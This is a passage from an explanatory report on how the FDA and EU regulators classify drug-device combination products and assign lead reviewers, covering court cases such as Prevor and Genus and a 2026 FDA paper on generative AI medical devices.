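Most products don't need a special decision because it is clear which center handles them. If the assignment is unclear or in dispute, the company developing the product (the sponsor) can file a request for designation with the Office of Combination Products. The FDA's *How to Write a Request for Designation (RFD)* (2011) advises sponsors to do this before they apply to test or sell the product. If a dispute arises later, the FDA may stop the review clock until it decides which center should do the review.

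The request can't exceed 15 pages, including attachments. The sponsor must describe what the product contains, how it is made, what test results exist and what the product is for. The sponsor must also describe every known mode of action, identify the primary one and recommend a lead center. If it can't identify a primary mode of action, it must use the fallback steps to decide which center to recommend.

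The Office has five business days to check that the request is complete. Once it has accepted the request for filing, the FDA has 60 calendar days from the filing date to issue a letter naming the lead center, so an incomplete request doesn't start the 60 days. If the FDA misses the deadline, the center that the sponsor recommended becomes the lead. This rule prevents disagreements between centers from delaying a company indefinitely, but it means that a missed deadline occasionally determines which center leads.

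A sponsor that disagrees with the letter has 15 days to ask for reconsideration, in no more than five pages and without new information. The FDA then has 15 days to answer. A sponsor with new data must file a new request. The letter is generally binding, but only for the product it describes, much as a test of an AI agent applies only to the configuration tested. The product may need a new decision if it gets a new component or intended use, or if evidence shows that it works differently from how the sponsor thought.

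A sponsor can also use an informal route, called a Pre-Request for Designation. The sponsor emails the FDA a description of the product and receives a written preliminary assessment, with reasons. Staff from the relevant centers take part in the review. *How to Prepare a Pre-Request for Designation (Pre-RFD)* (2025), revised that November, says the Office tries to check within ten business days that it has enough information, and then to answer within 60 calendar days.

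On the informal route, the 60 days are only a goal, and large or badly organised submissions may take longer. The sponsor doesn't get its preferred center by default if the answer is late. The assessment binds neither side, and it may no longer apply if the sponsor changes the product significantly. A sponsor can use this route at any point in development, as long as the product has a defined composition and proposed use. It can also ask for a meeting before submitting or after receiving the answer, and it can still file a formal request if it disagrees. The informal route makes sense for a company that wants to know which center to talk to, but a company about to commit to expensive trials has more reason to want a binding letter.

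### What the assignment leaves open

During the rulemaking, a commenter asked whether the primary mode of action would also determine which legal requirements apply and how closely the centers must work together. The FDA answered in the Federal Register that the primary mode of action determines "assignment only". The FDA decides separately whether the sponsor should submit one application or more, and of what kind. It might accept a single application for a device that contains a biological product, or require one for each part. The rule also doesn't cover manufacturing standards or the reporting of side effects.

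So the difference between the centers' usual routes to market, which makes companies care about the assignment, doesn't automatically follow from it. A device lead doesn't exempt the drug in a stent from scrutiny, and the sponsor still has to show that the drug is safe and effective as part of the product. The lead center can consult the others. In the example of the spinal implant with a painkiller, CDRH leads because the implant raises the most significant questions. But the FDA adds that delivering a painkiller in this new way raises important questions too, and that CDRH would consult or collaborate with CDER on them. (How well the centers cooperate once one of them has the lead is another matter.)

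The rule therefore assigns only one of the three duties in evaluation, reviewing the evidence. The sponsor is still responsible for producing and submitting evidence on the whole product, whichever center leads.

### Objections and the FDA's answers

Seventeen stakeholders commented on the proposed rule, and almost all supported at least part of it. The broadest objection in the Federal Register came from a commenter who wanted the FDA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the fallback steps were not in the statute and that the FDA hadn't adequately explained how it would decide which safety questions were similar or most significant.

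The FDA replied that for a small group of products, even the developer can't tell which action matters most, and the agency still has to assign those products to a center. It pointed to its worked examples, its list of factors and the summaries of past decisions on its website. These help a company whose product resembles an earlier one, but a company with a new kind of product still has to guess how the FDA will weigh the factors. The agency said openly that it wanted to keep the freedom to decide how to weigh them, which it considered essential for dealing with new technology.

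Another commenter feared that officials could abuse the "reasonable certainty" standard. The FDA answered that the standard was specific enough and that the agency would apply it appropriately. This is more of a promise than an argument, although outsiders can check the agency's decisions against its published examples.

One commenter worried that the phrase "therapeutic action" might bias assignments against CDRH, because people usually use it for drugs and biological products. The FDA responded that its definition of "therapeutic" is broad and also covers what devices do. In 2018 AdvaMed, a device industry group, was still pressing the FDA not to treat chemical action alone as proof of a drug's primary mode of action, according to RAPS's *AdvaMed Raises Questions With FDA’s Combo Product Proposed Rule* (2018).

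Several commenters wanted the rule to give more weight to the product's intended use, and one thought that intended use should dictate the primary mode of action. The FDA added "intended" to both definitions, which in the 2004 version had referred only to therapeutic effects, but it still considers how the product achieves those effects and what the data show. Another commenter wanted the fallback steps to include the sponsor's recommended center. The FDA said it already took the recommendation into account throughout, and pointed out that the recommendation prevails if the agency misses its deadline.

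Sponsors write the statement of intended use, so they have some influence over who reviews their product. A company could describe the contact lens mainly as a glaucoma treatment or mainly as a way to correct vision, and the FDA would have to judge whether the description fit the product.

Because the FDA gives weight to intended use, one product can also have two lead centers. The FDA accepted that separate centers may review the two uses if a company sells the same product for two purposes and a different action is primary in each, and it promised only to "strive to minimize the impact".

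## Disputes over which regulator has a product

The FDA must decide which parts of a combination product are drugs and which are devices before it can compare them. Companies sometimes dispute this decision, and a few have gone to court because a drug usually needs much more evidence than a device. The judges in these cases ruled on which question the FDA should have asked, but left the agency to answer it and classify the product.

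### A skin wash that rinses and neutralises

Prevor, a French company, makes Diphoterine Skin Wash for factory workers whose skin is splashed with a corrosive chemical. The liquid is about 96 percent water and 4 percent diphoterine, and it comes in a pressurised canister. The spray rinses the chemical off, and the diphoterine also neutralises acids and bases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2012) that Prevor had sold the wash outside the United States since 1996 and that it was registered as a device in Europe, Canada, Brazil and Australia.

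In August 2009 Prevor asked the FDA to confirm that the wash was a device, estimating that about 90 percent of its effect came from rinsing and about 10 percent from neutralising. The FDA agreed that the canister was a device but classified the liquid as a drug. That made the wash a combination product, and the FDA chose CDER, its drug center, to lead the review. In fiscal 2015 the filing fee was $5,018 for the common device route and $2.34 million for a new drug, according to law firm figures reported by Fierce Biotech.

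The dispute was over how to apply the rule that a device can't achieve its primary purposes through chemical action in or on the body. Both sides accepted that the wash had some chemical action, so they argued about how much would disqualify it as a device.

The FDA first said that a product could not be a device if it relied on chemical action "even in part" for one of its primary purposes, and it counted neutralising as a primary purpose. Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected this in 2012. She reasoned that "primary" means first in importance, and that the FDA had never explained why neutralising was a primary purpose rather than a secondary one. The agency insisted that a device could still have a trivial chemical effect, but its test gave no basis for that exception, and it could not cite an earlier decision that used the test.

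The FDA had also treated a similar product differently. Reactive Skin Decontamination Lotion, which the user applies with a sponge, removes or neutralises toxic chemicals on the skin. The FDA regulated it as a combination product led by the device center, because the sponge scrubs chemicals off, whereas Prevor's canister only delivers the liquid. Collyer found this distinction flimsy, since the force of the spray also helps wash chemicals away. She sent the case back to the agency.

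In 2013 the FDA reached the same result with a new argument. It held that the wash had a single purpose, preventing and minimising chemical burns, and that rinsing and neutralising were only means to that end. It added that a product was not a device if chemical action "meaningfully contributes" to its purpose. The FDA conceded that it might have classified the lotion wrongly. If it were deciding again, it would probably find the lotion's primary mode of action uncertain, use the fallback steps and perhaps choose the drug center.

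Prevor sued again in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In the second *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014), Collyer accepted the single purpose, which Prevor had stated in its own request, and found the FDA's distinctions between similar products reasonable enough. But she rejected the new test because contributing to a result is not the same as achieving it. In her view, the FDA was trying to bring back the stricter rule on chemical action that Congress had relaxed in 1990.

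The FDA objected that the law sets no minimum amount of chemical action and that the agency often has to classify products early. Collyer replied that the FDA didn't need to calculate an exact share, but that showing the product would not work as claimed without the chemical was not enough. She refused Prevor's request to declare the wash a device because that would have meant overruling the agency's scientists. Instead, she sent the case back to the FDA a second time.

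Four months later the FDA classified the liquid as a drug for the third time. In *Diphoterine® Skin Wash, Request for Designation* (2015), the agency adopted Collyer's wording and argued that neutralising does achieve the purpose. As part of its evidence, it compared the product with portable emergency showers, which have to deliver at least 20 gallons of water a minute for 15 minutes. Prevor's largest canister holds just over one gallon. The FDA reasoned that if so little liquid can prevent a burn, the chemistry must be responsible.

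The agency also reinterpreted two laboratory studies that Prevor had submitted to show the opposite. In both, a technician added liquid to 10 ml of sodium hydroxide, a strong base, until its pH fell from 14 to 9. In one study the beaker was full, so each addition pushed some of the base out. In the other, everything stayed in the container.

| Set-up | Prevor's solution needed | Water needed |
|---|---|---|
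| Beaker overflows | 68 ml | 149 ml |
| Nothing overflows | 2,250 ml | About 1,000 litres (calculated) |

Prevor's solution needed 33 times more volume in the set-up where nothing could overflow than in the other, so the company concluded that pushing the chemical away accounted for most of the effect. The FDA instead compared the solution with water. Water needed more than twice the volume in one set-up and over 400 times in the other, so the agency concluded that neutralising the chemical mattered most.

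Both calculations are correct, and they show why a figure like 90 percent has little meaning here. The two actions work together, so the share each contributes depends on what the other is doing. The same difficulty arises with an AI agent's model and scaffold. The FDA also pointed out that adding liquid to a beaker is not much like spraying it on an arm, so the studies are poor evidence about burns.

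In its 2015 decision, the FDA assigned the wash to CDER, more than five years after Prevor's request. The agency would not review whether the wash worked until Prevor applied to sell it, so it had to decide how the wash would prevent burns if it did work. The decision also left the legal standard rather vague. Chemical action has to be more than just necessary to the result, but on the FDA's reading it does not have to outweigh physical action, and nobody has defined the threshold between the two.

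### What the Cures Act changed

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which changed the rules for combination products in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 353*. The Act added the definition of primary mode of action to the statute and barred the FDA from finding that a product's primary mode of action is that of a drug or biological product "solely because" the product has any chemical action in or on the body.

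A sponsor that disagrees with the FDA's finding can also demand a substantive explanation, which must refer to the scientific evidence the sponsor supplied and any other evidence the FDA relied on. This requirement addresses Collyer's complaint in 2012 that the agency had announced a conclusion without giving its analysis.

The sponsor can also propose studies, in the laboratory or in patients, to find out whether the chemical action matters to the product's main effect. The sponsor and the FDA then have up to 90 days to try to agree on a design. If they agree and the sponsor runs a study, the FDA must consider the results when it re-evaluates its decision. The original decision stands in the meantime.

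Agreement on a study design could have spared Prevor years of argument over beaker experiments. But the sponsor has to pay for the study, the FDA can reject a design it considers poor, and the sponsor has no provisional right to use the cheaper route while it waits.

The ban on relying "solely" on chemical action is also limited to cases where the FDA chooses the primary mode of action of a combination product. It does not cover the earlier decision about whether one part is a drug, which is where Prevor lost. Once the FDA had classified the liquid as a drug, it found that the drug provided the primary mode of action because the liquid acts on the skin and the canister only delivers it. The agency could probably have given that reason under the new law too.

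### A barium drink that the FDA chose to call a drug

Genus Medical Technologies sells Vanilla SilQ, a barium sulfate drink that patients take before an X-ray. The barium coats the gut and absorbs X-rays, so the gut stands out from the tissue around it. Substances that make scans clearer in this way are called contrast agents.

Genus estimated that getting the drink to market as a device would cost about $60,000. As a drug, it would cost more than $500,000, plus over $186,000 a year to stay on the market. After an inspection in 2016, the FDA warned Genus that its products were drugs. Genus filed a request for designation, and the FDA reached the same conclusion.

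In this case the FDA accepted that the drink appeared to meet the definition of a device, and didn't rely on chemical action. It claimed that it could choose to regulate the drink as a drug anyway. The FDA wanted the same rules for all contrast agents, and some of them act chemically and can only be drugs. It also had in mind a 1997 case brought by Bracco Diagnostics, in which a court had criticised it for regulating similar products differently.

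The FDA based its claim on an overlap between the legal definitions of a drug and a device. A drug is any article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A device has the same kind of purpose, but it must also be an instrument, implant or similar article and must not work mainly through chemical action in or on the body. Almost any device therefore also fits the definition of a drug. That definition expressly excluded devices until Congress deleted the exclusion in 1990, and the FDA argued that the deletion allowed it to choose to regulate a device as a drug instead.

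The D.C. Circuit ruled against the FDA in *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). Writing for the majority, Judge Karen Henderson applied the principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one, and found the definition of a device more specific than that of a drug. She added that the FDA must regulate drugs under the drug rules and devices under the device rules. Nobody argued that it should apply both sets of rules to one product.

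Henderson also considered the system Congress had built, which sorts devices into three classes by risk, with expert panels advising on the classification. That system would make little sense if the FDA could move any device into the drug system regardless of its risk. She gave a more modest explanation for the 1990 deletion, which was that Congress had to remove the exclusion so that the FDA could handle products containing both a drug and a device.

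The judges were particularly troubled that the FDA could name no limit on its power except ordinary judicial review, in which courts defer to agencies on technical matters. The FDA appears to have used that power sparingly. Besides contrast agents, the parties could identify only sunscreen as a product that the agency treated as a drug even when it might meet the definition of a device. But a company can't rely on an agency's past restraint when it makes plans, so the court's objection was fair.

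Judge Cornelia Pillard agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone too far. In her view, the definitions partly overlap, and the FDA needs some discretion in borderline cases. She thought the agency had erred by ignoring the requirement that a device be an instrument or something similar, and by relying on little more than administrative convenience. She would have told the agency to reconsider for those reasons.

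The majority did not decide whether a drink can count as an instrument "or other similar or related article". It also did not decide whether Vanilla SilQ works chemically, as Bracco, a competitor, argued in support of the FDA. The ruling makes an exception for combination products, so the primary mode of action still determines which FDA center takes the lead in regulating them.

### Reclassification and a new law

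The government did not appeal. The FDA announced in an August notice, *Genus Medical Technologies LLC Versus Food and Drug Administration* (2021), that it would regulate products meeting both the drug and device definitions as devices unless Congress had indicated otherwise. It would re-examine imaging agents in particular, because for two decades it had generally regulated them as drugs without considering how each one worked. It also planned to publish a list of approved drugs that would probably be regulated as devices.

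Groups representing both drug and device makers opposed the FDA's plan, which drew 37 comments, RAPS reported. Some sponsors had already received letters refusing or questioning their applications because of the change, according to *US FDA’s Reclassification Of Certain Drugs As Devices May Be 'Seismic Event'* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. Makers of eye drops objected that the FDA had for years accepted their bottle tips and caps under drug rules and was now asking how they would meet device quality rules, according to an article reposted by ICUS. The FDA later gave makers 12 months to comply for eye products it was reclassifying as combination products, Pink Sheet reported in *Imaging Drugs Make Jump To Devices In New Decision By FDA*.

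These objections suggest that sponsors don't always want to be regulated as device makers. Prevor and Genus did because they had not yet paid for drug approval. A company that already has approval has paid most of that cost, and switching systems means new paperwork, inspections and perhaps new competitors with cheaper products. In both situations, companies argued for the route that would cost them less from then on. Their accounts of how a product works may be honest, but an evaluator has good reason to check them.

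In December 2022, Congress passed a law classifying all contrast agents, radioactive drugs, and over-the-counter drugs sold under the FDA's standard conditions as drugs, not devices. The definition of a contrast agent covers products like Vanilla SilQ, so the law undid Genus's victory after about 20 months. Congress waived the application fee for products that companies were legally selling as devices on September 30, 2022.

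The new law let the FDA treat contrast agents consistently, as it had wanted, but did not grant the general power it had claimed. The rule from the Genus case still applies to other products unless another provision points to a different classification. In June 2024, the FDA announced that the further notices it had planned were unnecessary. Some eye products still need case-by-case decisions, according to Pink Sheet's *Contrast Agents Regain ‘Drug’ Status*.

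A list of named products is easier to apply than a test of how each product works. But the list covers an inert barium drink along with agents that act chemically in the body, so the drink's maker has to meet the drug requirements whether or not the drink's risks justify them.

### Nasal drops with an unknown mechanism

European law draws a similar line between medicines and medical devices. A device may contain a substance, but it has to work mainly by physical means. A product that acts by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means is a medicine "by function". A product can also be a medicine "by presentation" if its maker presents it as, for instance, a treatment for a disease.

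Two companies sold nasal drops in Germany as medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), one advertised its drops as soothing irritated nasal membranes and helping them regenerate during a cold, and the other claimed that its drops cleaned and drained a blocked nose. The German medicines regulator considered both products medicines that needed authorisation before sale, according to the consultancy Johner Institute. The companies challenged this, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court put four questions to the EU's highest court.

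In *L. GmbH and H. Ltd v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023), the CJEU considered products whose principal mode of action science has not established. Such a product is neither a medical device nor a medicine by function, according to Plesner's *New EU judgment on the classification of borderline products* (2023). It can still be a medicine by presentation, in which case it can't also be a device.

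A company therefore cannot call its product a device merely because nobody has proved that it works like a drug, and a regulator cannot call it a medicine by function on suspicion alone. When the mechanism is unknown, the decision may depend on the packaging and advertising, which are easy to examine. The rule gives companies a reason to study how their products work, but it also means that two chemically identical drops could have different legal status because their makers claim different things for them.

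Under American law, a combination product gets a lead center even if the FDA can't identify its primary mode of action, because the agency has fallback steps for assigning one. The European ruling provides no such default, so a product with an unknown mechanism and cautious advertising may fall outside both the medicines rules and the device rules.

In a later case about similar nasal drops from the same company, Germany's Federal Administrative Court relied on the European ruling and confirmed that the drops were a medicine needing authorisation, as Taylor Wessing (2026) reports. The company had sold them as a device, but the court held that this did not prevent them from being a medicine by presentation.

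Knowing how a product works does not always settle which regulator has it. A German company sold products containing D-mannose, a sugar, as medical devices for preventing and treating certain urinary infections. An association that protects its members' commercial interests challenged this, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CJEU Rules on Medical Devices with Reversible Molecular Interactions*. The sugar binds to bacteria and can later release them, and the parties disagreed about whether that counted as pharmacological action. In March 2025 the EU court decided that it did. Mondaq reports that companies must therefore withdraw D-mannose products they had been selling as devices or food supplements.

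## What falls between FDA centers after a lead is chosen

A prefilled injector pen normally goes to CDER, the FDA's drug center, because the drug provides most of the therapeutic effect. But a jammed spring or a misleading dose window can also harm the patient, and the FDA's device engineers work at CDRH, the device center. CDER therefore has to notice that it needs their help, request it through what the FDA calls an intercenter consult, and decide what to do with the answer.

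### How one center asks another

The FDA's *Combination Product Review, Intercenter Consult Process Study* (2015) reports that consults increased dramatically after 2003, even though the number of applications for combination products had been fairly steady since 2007. To find out how consults were working, the agency's planning staff ran four focus groups with CDER and CDRH reviewers and held 18 interviews with other officials.

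Reviewers didn't always know where to send a request or how to follow it up, and the requests they received were often incomplete. They had trouble getting into each other's databases. The centers worked to different timetables and expected different data from companies. The FDA had a manual for consults but hadn't revised it since June 2004, and the study team thought newer reviewers might not know it existed.

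The centers also had little financial reason to help each other. Companies pay fees to the FDA in return for reviews by agreed dates, but a lead center did not reimburse another center for staff time spent on a consult. Reviewers sometimes gave consults a lower priority than their own center's fee-funded work, although the FDA found that most groups still met the deadlines they were given.

In 2014 an industry group, the Combination Products Coalition, surveyed firms that had worked on more than 80 applications between them. Eighty percent of respondents reported significant problems caused by surprise requests late in a review. Seventy percent reported delays, most commonly of more than a year. The FDA later attached the results to its consult procedure, *Inter-Center Consult Request Process* (2018).

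Coordination can fail within an FDA center as well as between centers. In one case that the coalition described, a company tested its instructions for use, revised them after comments from CDER and CDRH, and ran a final study with the FDA's apparent agreement. Another group inside CDER that had not been involved before then recommended significant changes without giving specific reasons. In a different case, CDRH accepted tests of people using a product in simulated conditions, but CDER then asked for tests in actual use.

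The coalition wanted each review to have one team leader with the authority to bring the groups together and settle on a single FDA position. The coalition represents the companies, and its examples leave out the FDA's side. But the agency's own study found much the same communication problems, so the complaints were probably more than lobbying.

Robert Califf, then the deputy commissioner for medical products, endorsed the study's recommendations. The FDA began piloting a new procedure in August 2016 and extended it to all consults between the three centers in June 2018. It now works roughly as follows:

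1. The lead center decides whether it needs another center's expertise. It writes down its specific questions, where to find the relevant material and when it needs an answer.
2. If it is unclear who should answer, the Office of Combination Products arranges a meeting to work out what expertise the review needs.
3. The consulted center assigns a reviewer, who joins the lead center's team and can attend meetings with the company.
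4. The reviewer answers the questions, and the lead center decides whether to accept the advice. If it disagrees, it must discuss this with the consulted center before acting.
5. If the two centers still disagree, they take the matter to more senior staff and, if necessary, to a formal dispute process.

This makes it much clearer who decides, but the consulted reviewer may answer only the questions in the request. A CDRH engineer who spots a different problem with the pen has to raise it with CDER, which decides whether to ask about it. The procedure also doesn't provide the independent team leader that the coalition wanted. The Office of Combination Products oversees timing and tries to keep the centers' advice consistent, but the lead center still makes the decision.

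*Assessment of Combination Product Review Practices in PDUFA VI* (2020), by the outside firm Eastern Research Group, examined 86 requests from CDER to CDRH to see how well the new procedure worked. CDER sent 56 percent of them within the recommended 7 to 14 days of receiving the application. CDRH assigned 53 percent to a reviewer within the recommended two or three days and finished only 34 percent by the date CDER requested.

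The last figure probably overstates the problem, because CDRH staff thought some of the requested deadlines were unreasonably short and sometimes emailed an answer before sending the official version. Eastern Research Group judged the process "fundamentally sound", but reviewers at different centers still had trouble with each other's databases. The firm recommended that CDRH consider tracking consults alongside its other work. The FDA's own study had recommended better database access and workload tracking five years earlier.

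Those percentages measure how fast CDRH answered, not how often CDER failed to ask a question that mattered. The evidence the company has to submit is one safeguard. Under guidance the FDA issued in 2022, a single application for a combination product should allow an evaluation of each part "substantially similar" to the one it would get alone, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on premarket review of combination products* (2022). The maker of the injector pen should therefore include engineering and performance data on the pen even though CDER leads, but whether a device engineer reads the data still depends on the consult.

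### Manufacturing rules

The parts of a combination product keep their legal status after a company puts them together. A factory that fills syringes is making both a drug and a device, so it has to follow the manufacturing rules for both. Congress created the system for assigning combination products to a lead center in 1990, but no regulation explained how to apply two sets of manufacturing rules to one product until 2013. The FDA issued draft guidance in 2004 and proposed a regulation in 2009. The final rule, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements for Combination Products* (2013), took effect that July.

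By then the two sets of duties had applied in parallel for more than 22 years. The FDA worried that factories might apply the rules inconsistently and make unsafe products, or might build two quality systems that largely duplicated each other.

The 2013 rule lets a manufacturer choose. It can comply with both sets of rules in full, or it can run one system and add the provisions from the other that its own system doesn't cover. As issued, the rule required these additions:

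| Main system | What the manufacturer must add |
|---|---|
| Drug rules | Management responsibility, design controls, purchasing controls, correcting and preventing faults, installation, servicing |
| Device rules | Testing of components and containers, calculation of yield, tamper-evident packaging, expiry dates, testing before release, stability testing, special tests, reserve samples |

The additions show what each system lacked. Drug rules covered batch testing extensively but had no equivalent of the design controls that device makers must follow. If only the lead center's rules had applied, the maker of a drug-led injector pen could have skipped those controls.

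Biological products get no such reduction, and their manufacturing rules apply in addition to the rest. If two requirements conflict, the one more specific to the part in question prevails. A plant that makes only the drug or only the device follows only the rules for that part. The FDA intended the requirements to be the same whichever center leads, so they depend on what is in the product.

### Reporting harm after a product goes on sale

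Drug and device makers also had different duties and deadlines for reporting injuries and faults. The FDA discussed the problem at a public hearing in 2002 and proposed a rule in 2009. The final rule, *Postmarketing Safety Reporting for Combination Products* (2016), took effect in January 2017, though companies had longer to comply with some provisions.

The FDA decided to build on its existing reporting systems because they were broadly similar and companies already knew them. Some companies and other commenters had suggested an entirely new system. Under the rule, a company first follows the reporting requirements for the type of application that got its product approved, then adds certain reports for the product's other parts. For example, it must report malfunctions if the product includes a device, and send alerts about certain quality problems if it includes a drug. One report can satisfy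 several requirements.

If the maker of a rescue inhaler approved under a new drug application finds that a design flaw has caused a reportable injury, it must file a five-day report, according to OINDP News' *FDA issues final guidance on postmarket safety reports for combination products* (2019), which takes the example from FDA guidance. This requirement comes from the device rules, which apply even though the FDA approved the inhaler as a drug.

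If two companies hold separate approvals for the parts of one combination product, they must also share certain safety information with each other. The FDA had proposed giving them five calendar days. But the rule covers only companies that hold an application to market the product or one of its parts, so a supplier that makes a valve for the inhaler and has no application has no duties under it. If a regulator copied the rule for AI, Company B, which supplies the drug-interaction database for the invented prescription agent, would have no duties either.

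### A drug company that won't cooperate

A combination product can consist of two products that different companies sell separately, such as a light-emitting device and a drug that the light activates. The FDA calls such products cross-labeled because the instructions for one direct the user to the other. It generally allows separate applications for the two parts, which works well if both companies want the combination to succeed.

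The difficulty arises when a device maker wants to use an already marketed drug in a new way, such as at a different dose or in a different part of the body. The drug's label then normally has to change too, but the drug company may see no reason to apply for the change.

Mercator MedSystems had this problem with a device called Bullfrog. Doctors pass it through a blood vessel, where a balloon pushes a tiny needle through the vessel wall to inject a drug into the surrounding tissue. The company was testing it with dexamethasone, an old drug, to reduce inflammation after doctors reopened an artery. The drug's label didn't mention injection around blood vessels.

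Kirk Seward, Mercator's president, told a public hearing that the company had asked makers of generic dexamethasone to update their labels or let Mercator refer to their confidential files at the FDA, and that none was interested (FDA, *Devices Proposed for a New Use with an Approved, Marketed Drug*, hearing transcript, 2017). Seward thought their refusal made sense. A new use brings new liability, and many generics sell for less than $10 a vial. Buyers could also switch to a rival's identical drug, so a company that changed its label would take on the liability while its competitors shared the sales.

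The FDA (2017) had called the hearing to discuss a possible way around such refusals. The device maker could apply for approval of the combined use through the device system, without any change to the drug's label, if it met five conditions:

- It would have to prove that the new use of the drug was safe and effective, by the standard for drugs and for every version of the drug that its label covered.
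- It would have to show that differences between the two labels wouldn't lead to mistakes.
- It would need a way to deal with later changes to the drug, such as periodic testing, since the drug company wouldn't warn it about them.
- It would need a plan to detect, report and respond to harm from the combined use.
- It would have to do all this without the drug company's confidential data.

When the third condition came up at the hearing, Seward was confident that all the generic versions Mercator used had exactly the same ingredients. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at CDER, pointed out that drug formulations change fairly often. Company C, the prescription agent's integrator, would find this condition even harder to meet because its model can change quickly.

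Khaudeja Bano, a safety physician, asked how two companies "not even talking to each other" would carry out a recall, and what would happen to patients if the drug company stopped making the drug. *Devices Referencing Drugs* (Mezher, 2017) reports that Bradley Thompson, speaking for the Combination Products Coalition, warned that an easy route could discourage companies from cooperating at all. He also argued that if the drug provided the primary mode of action, the device maker should have to file a drug application.

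There was also a case for giving device makers some route. Melodie Domurad of Merit Medical, which makes devices for treating liver cancer, described a procedure in which doctors deliver chemotherapy to a tumour and block the vessel behind it. She said about half of patients with the main type of liver cancer were receiving this as their primary treatment, although the FDA had never approved a blocking device for it. Doctors were choosing their own drugs, devices and doses, which made the studies hard to compare. Merit had a commercial interest in an easier route, but her example shows that refusing to review a combination doesn't necessarily stop doctors from using it.

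In May 2020 the FDA said that it had considered the comments and did not intend to pursue the approach "at this time" (*Notice of Followup to Notice of Public Hearing and Request for Comments*, 2020). It gave no further explanation and announced no alternative. The FDA can therefore choose a lead center for a cross-labeled product and still not receive an application it can approve, because the company that would have to change the drug's label has nothing to gain from doing so.

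### Who can sue

An injured patient's chance of compensation can also depend on how a product reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a high-risk device generally blocks state-law suits that would impose different safety requirements. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over the warnings on an FDA-approved prescription drug. So the courts usually act as a second check, after the FDA, on makers of new drugs, but much less often on makers of fully approved high-risk devices.

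According to *Emergent Regulatory Systems and Their Challenges* (Horvath, 2019), this difference has a reasonable explanation. Some of a new drug's risks appear only after very large numbers of people have taken it, and lawsuits then force the company to produce more information. People have traditionally thought of device risks as more predictable, because engineers know the components and where they will act. On this view, lawsuits would add less to what the FDA already knows about a device.

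Combination products upset this arrangement. In scores of cases over products that combine a new drug with a high-risk device, lower courts have applied *Riegel* and dismissed claims. Horvath objects that patients then face the less predictable risks of a new drug with only the protection designed for devices. The FDA's approval process for high-risk devices is demanding, but he considers it less rigorous than the one for new drugs.

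Horvath estimates that these rulings expose "thousands or millions" of Americans to products with poorly understood risks. With a range that wide, he is arguing about what could happen rather than counting injuries. The Supreme Court, for its part, limited lawsuits in *Riegel* because it worried about the effect on innovation if juries applied the law of 50 states to every new device. Horvath's stronger point is that this reason for protecting device makers doesn't obviously extend to a drug inside the device.

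The choice of lead center can affect which of these outcomes a patient gets. The FDA's 2005 rule left the type of application open, but RAPS reported that under the 2022 guidance, a product's primary mode of action generally determines the application type as well as the lead center. A drug-led product would go through a drug application, and a high-risk device-led product could go through the approval process that blocks many lawsuits.

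In the FDA's example, a glaucoma contact lens went to CDER because of questions about the drug. If the hardest questions had been about a novel, high-risk lens, CDRH would have led, and a patient with the same injury from the same drug might have found it much harder to sue. The FDA's criteria concern therapeutic effect and expertise, and the agency wrote them down three years before *Riegel*, so it is hard to believe that anyone meant the choice of lead center to determine who gets compensation.

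### Europe's compulsory opinion

The EU has a different way to ensure that someone looks at the device. It applies when a medicine and a device form a single, non-reusable product meant only for use in that combination, such as a prefilled syringe, a patch or an inhaler. About a quarter of the medicines authorised centrally for the whole EU include a device, and most of those are products of this kind, according to European Medicines Agency (EMA) figures in RAPS's *EMA kicks off series of EU MDR/IVDR guidance*.

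A medicines authority used to do the entire review, but Article 117 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation now adds a notified body, an organisation that a national authority designates to assess devices. EMA's *Webinar on the implementation of Article 117 of the Medical Device Regulation* compares the two systems. The notified body reviews the safety and performance of the device part, and its opinion goes to the medicines authority in the application to sell the medicine.

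The notified body confirms only whether the device meets the relevant general safety and performance requirements, then gives its report to the manufacturer to include in the application, as BSI, itself a notified body, explains in its guide *Drug-device combination products application process*. The medicines authority still judges the medicine as a whole.

The law requires a device specialist to assess a prefilled pen, which avoids the FDA's problem of a lead center not realising it needs an engineer. But the specialist's opinion reaches the medicines authority through the manufacturer, whereas a consulted FDA reviewer joins the lead center's team and can attend its meetings with the company. A fault that depends on both the drug and the pen, such as a formula that thickens in the cold until the spring can't push it out, could be harder to spot if each reviewer concentrates on one part.

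Companies and regulators raised similar concerns while the EU was implementing the rule. The main issues in the EMA presentation were who would be responsible for what, how much the notified body's opinion should cover and how to avoid duplicating work. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, responded with a standard format in its *Proposal for a Notified Body Opinion Template* (2021), so that opinions from different bodies would cover the same topics.

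The opinion can also go out of date. A company may need a new or updated opinion on the device even if it changes only the medicine, according to Citeline's *EMA Answers More Questions For Manufacturers of Drug-Device Combos*. This makes sense if, for instance, the company wants to sell the same pen to patients with arthritis, who may struggle to press the button.

Consultation also works in the other direction for medical devices made of substances that the body has to absorb for the device to work. The notified body leads on these but must seek a scientific opinion from a medicines authority, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers for applicants, marketing authorisation holders of medicinal products* (2025). The lead must therefore consult in both cases. Article 117 would do little for a company like Mercator, though, because its device and the dexamethasone are separate products from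 separate companies.

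## How the FDA proposes to handle medical products built on someone else's model

A company that builds a medical product on someone else's foundation model has a problem much like Mercator's. It must show that the product is safe, but the model's developer holds much of the information and may have little reason to share it. The developer can also change the model once the product is on sale.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, dated 18 August 2026, contains some ideas for handling medical products built on someone else's model. The 30-page discussion paper comes from CDRH, the FDA's device center, and includes 26 questions for the public. It covers devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other open-ended output.

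The FDA wrote the paper to gather comments, and it is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. According to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA took a similar first step for AI devices in general in 2019 and issued key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual products. The first companies to submit generative AI devices may therefore influence FDA policy before the agency issues guidance on them.

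### Testing the finished device

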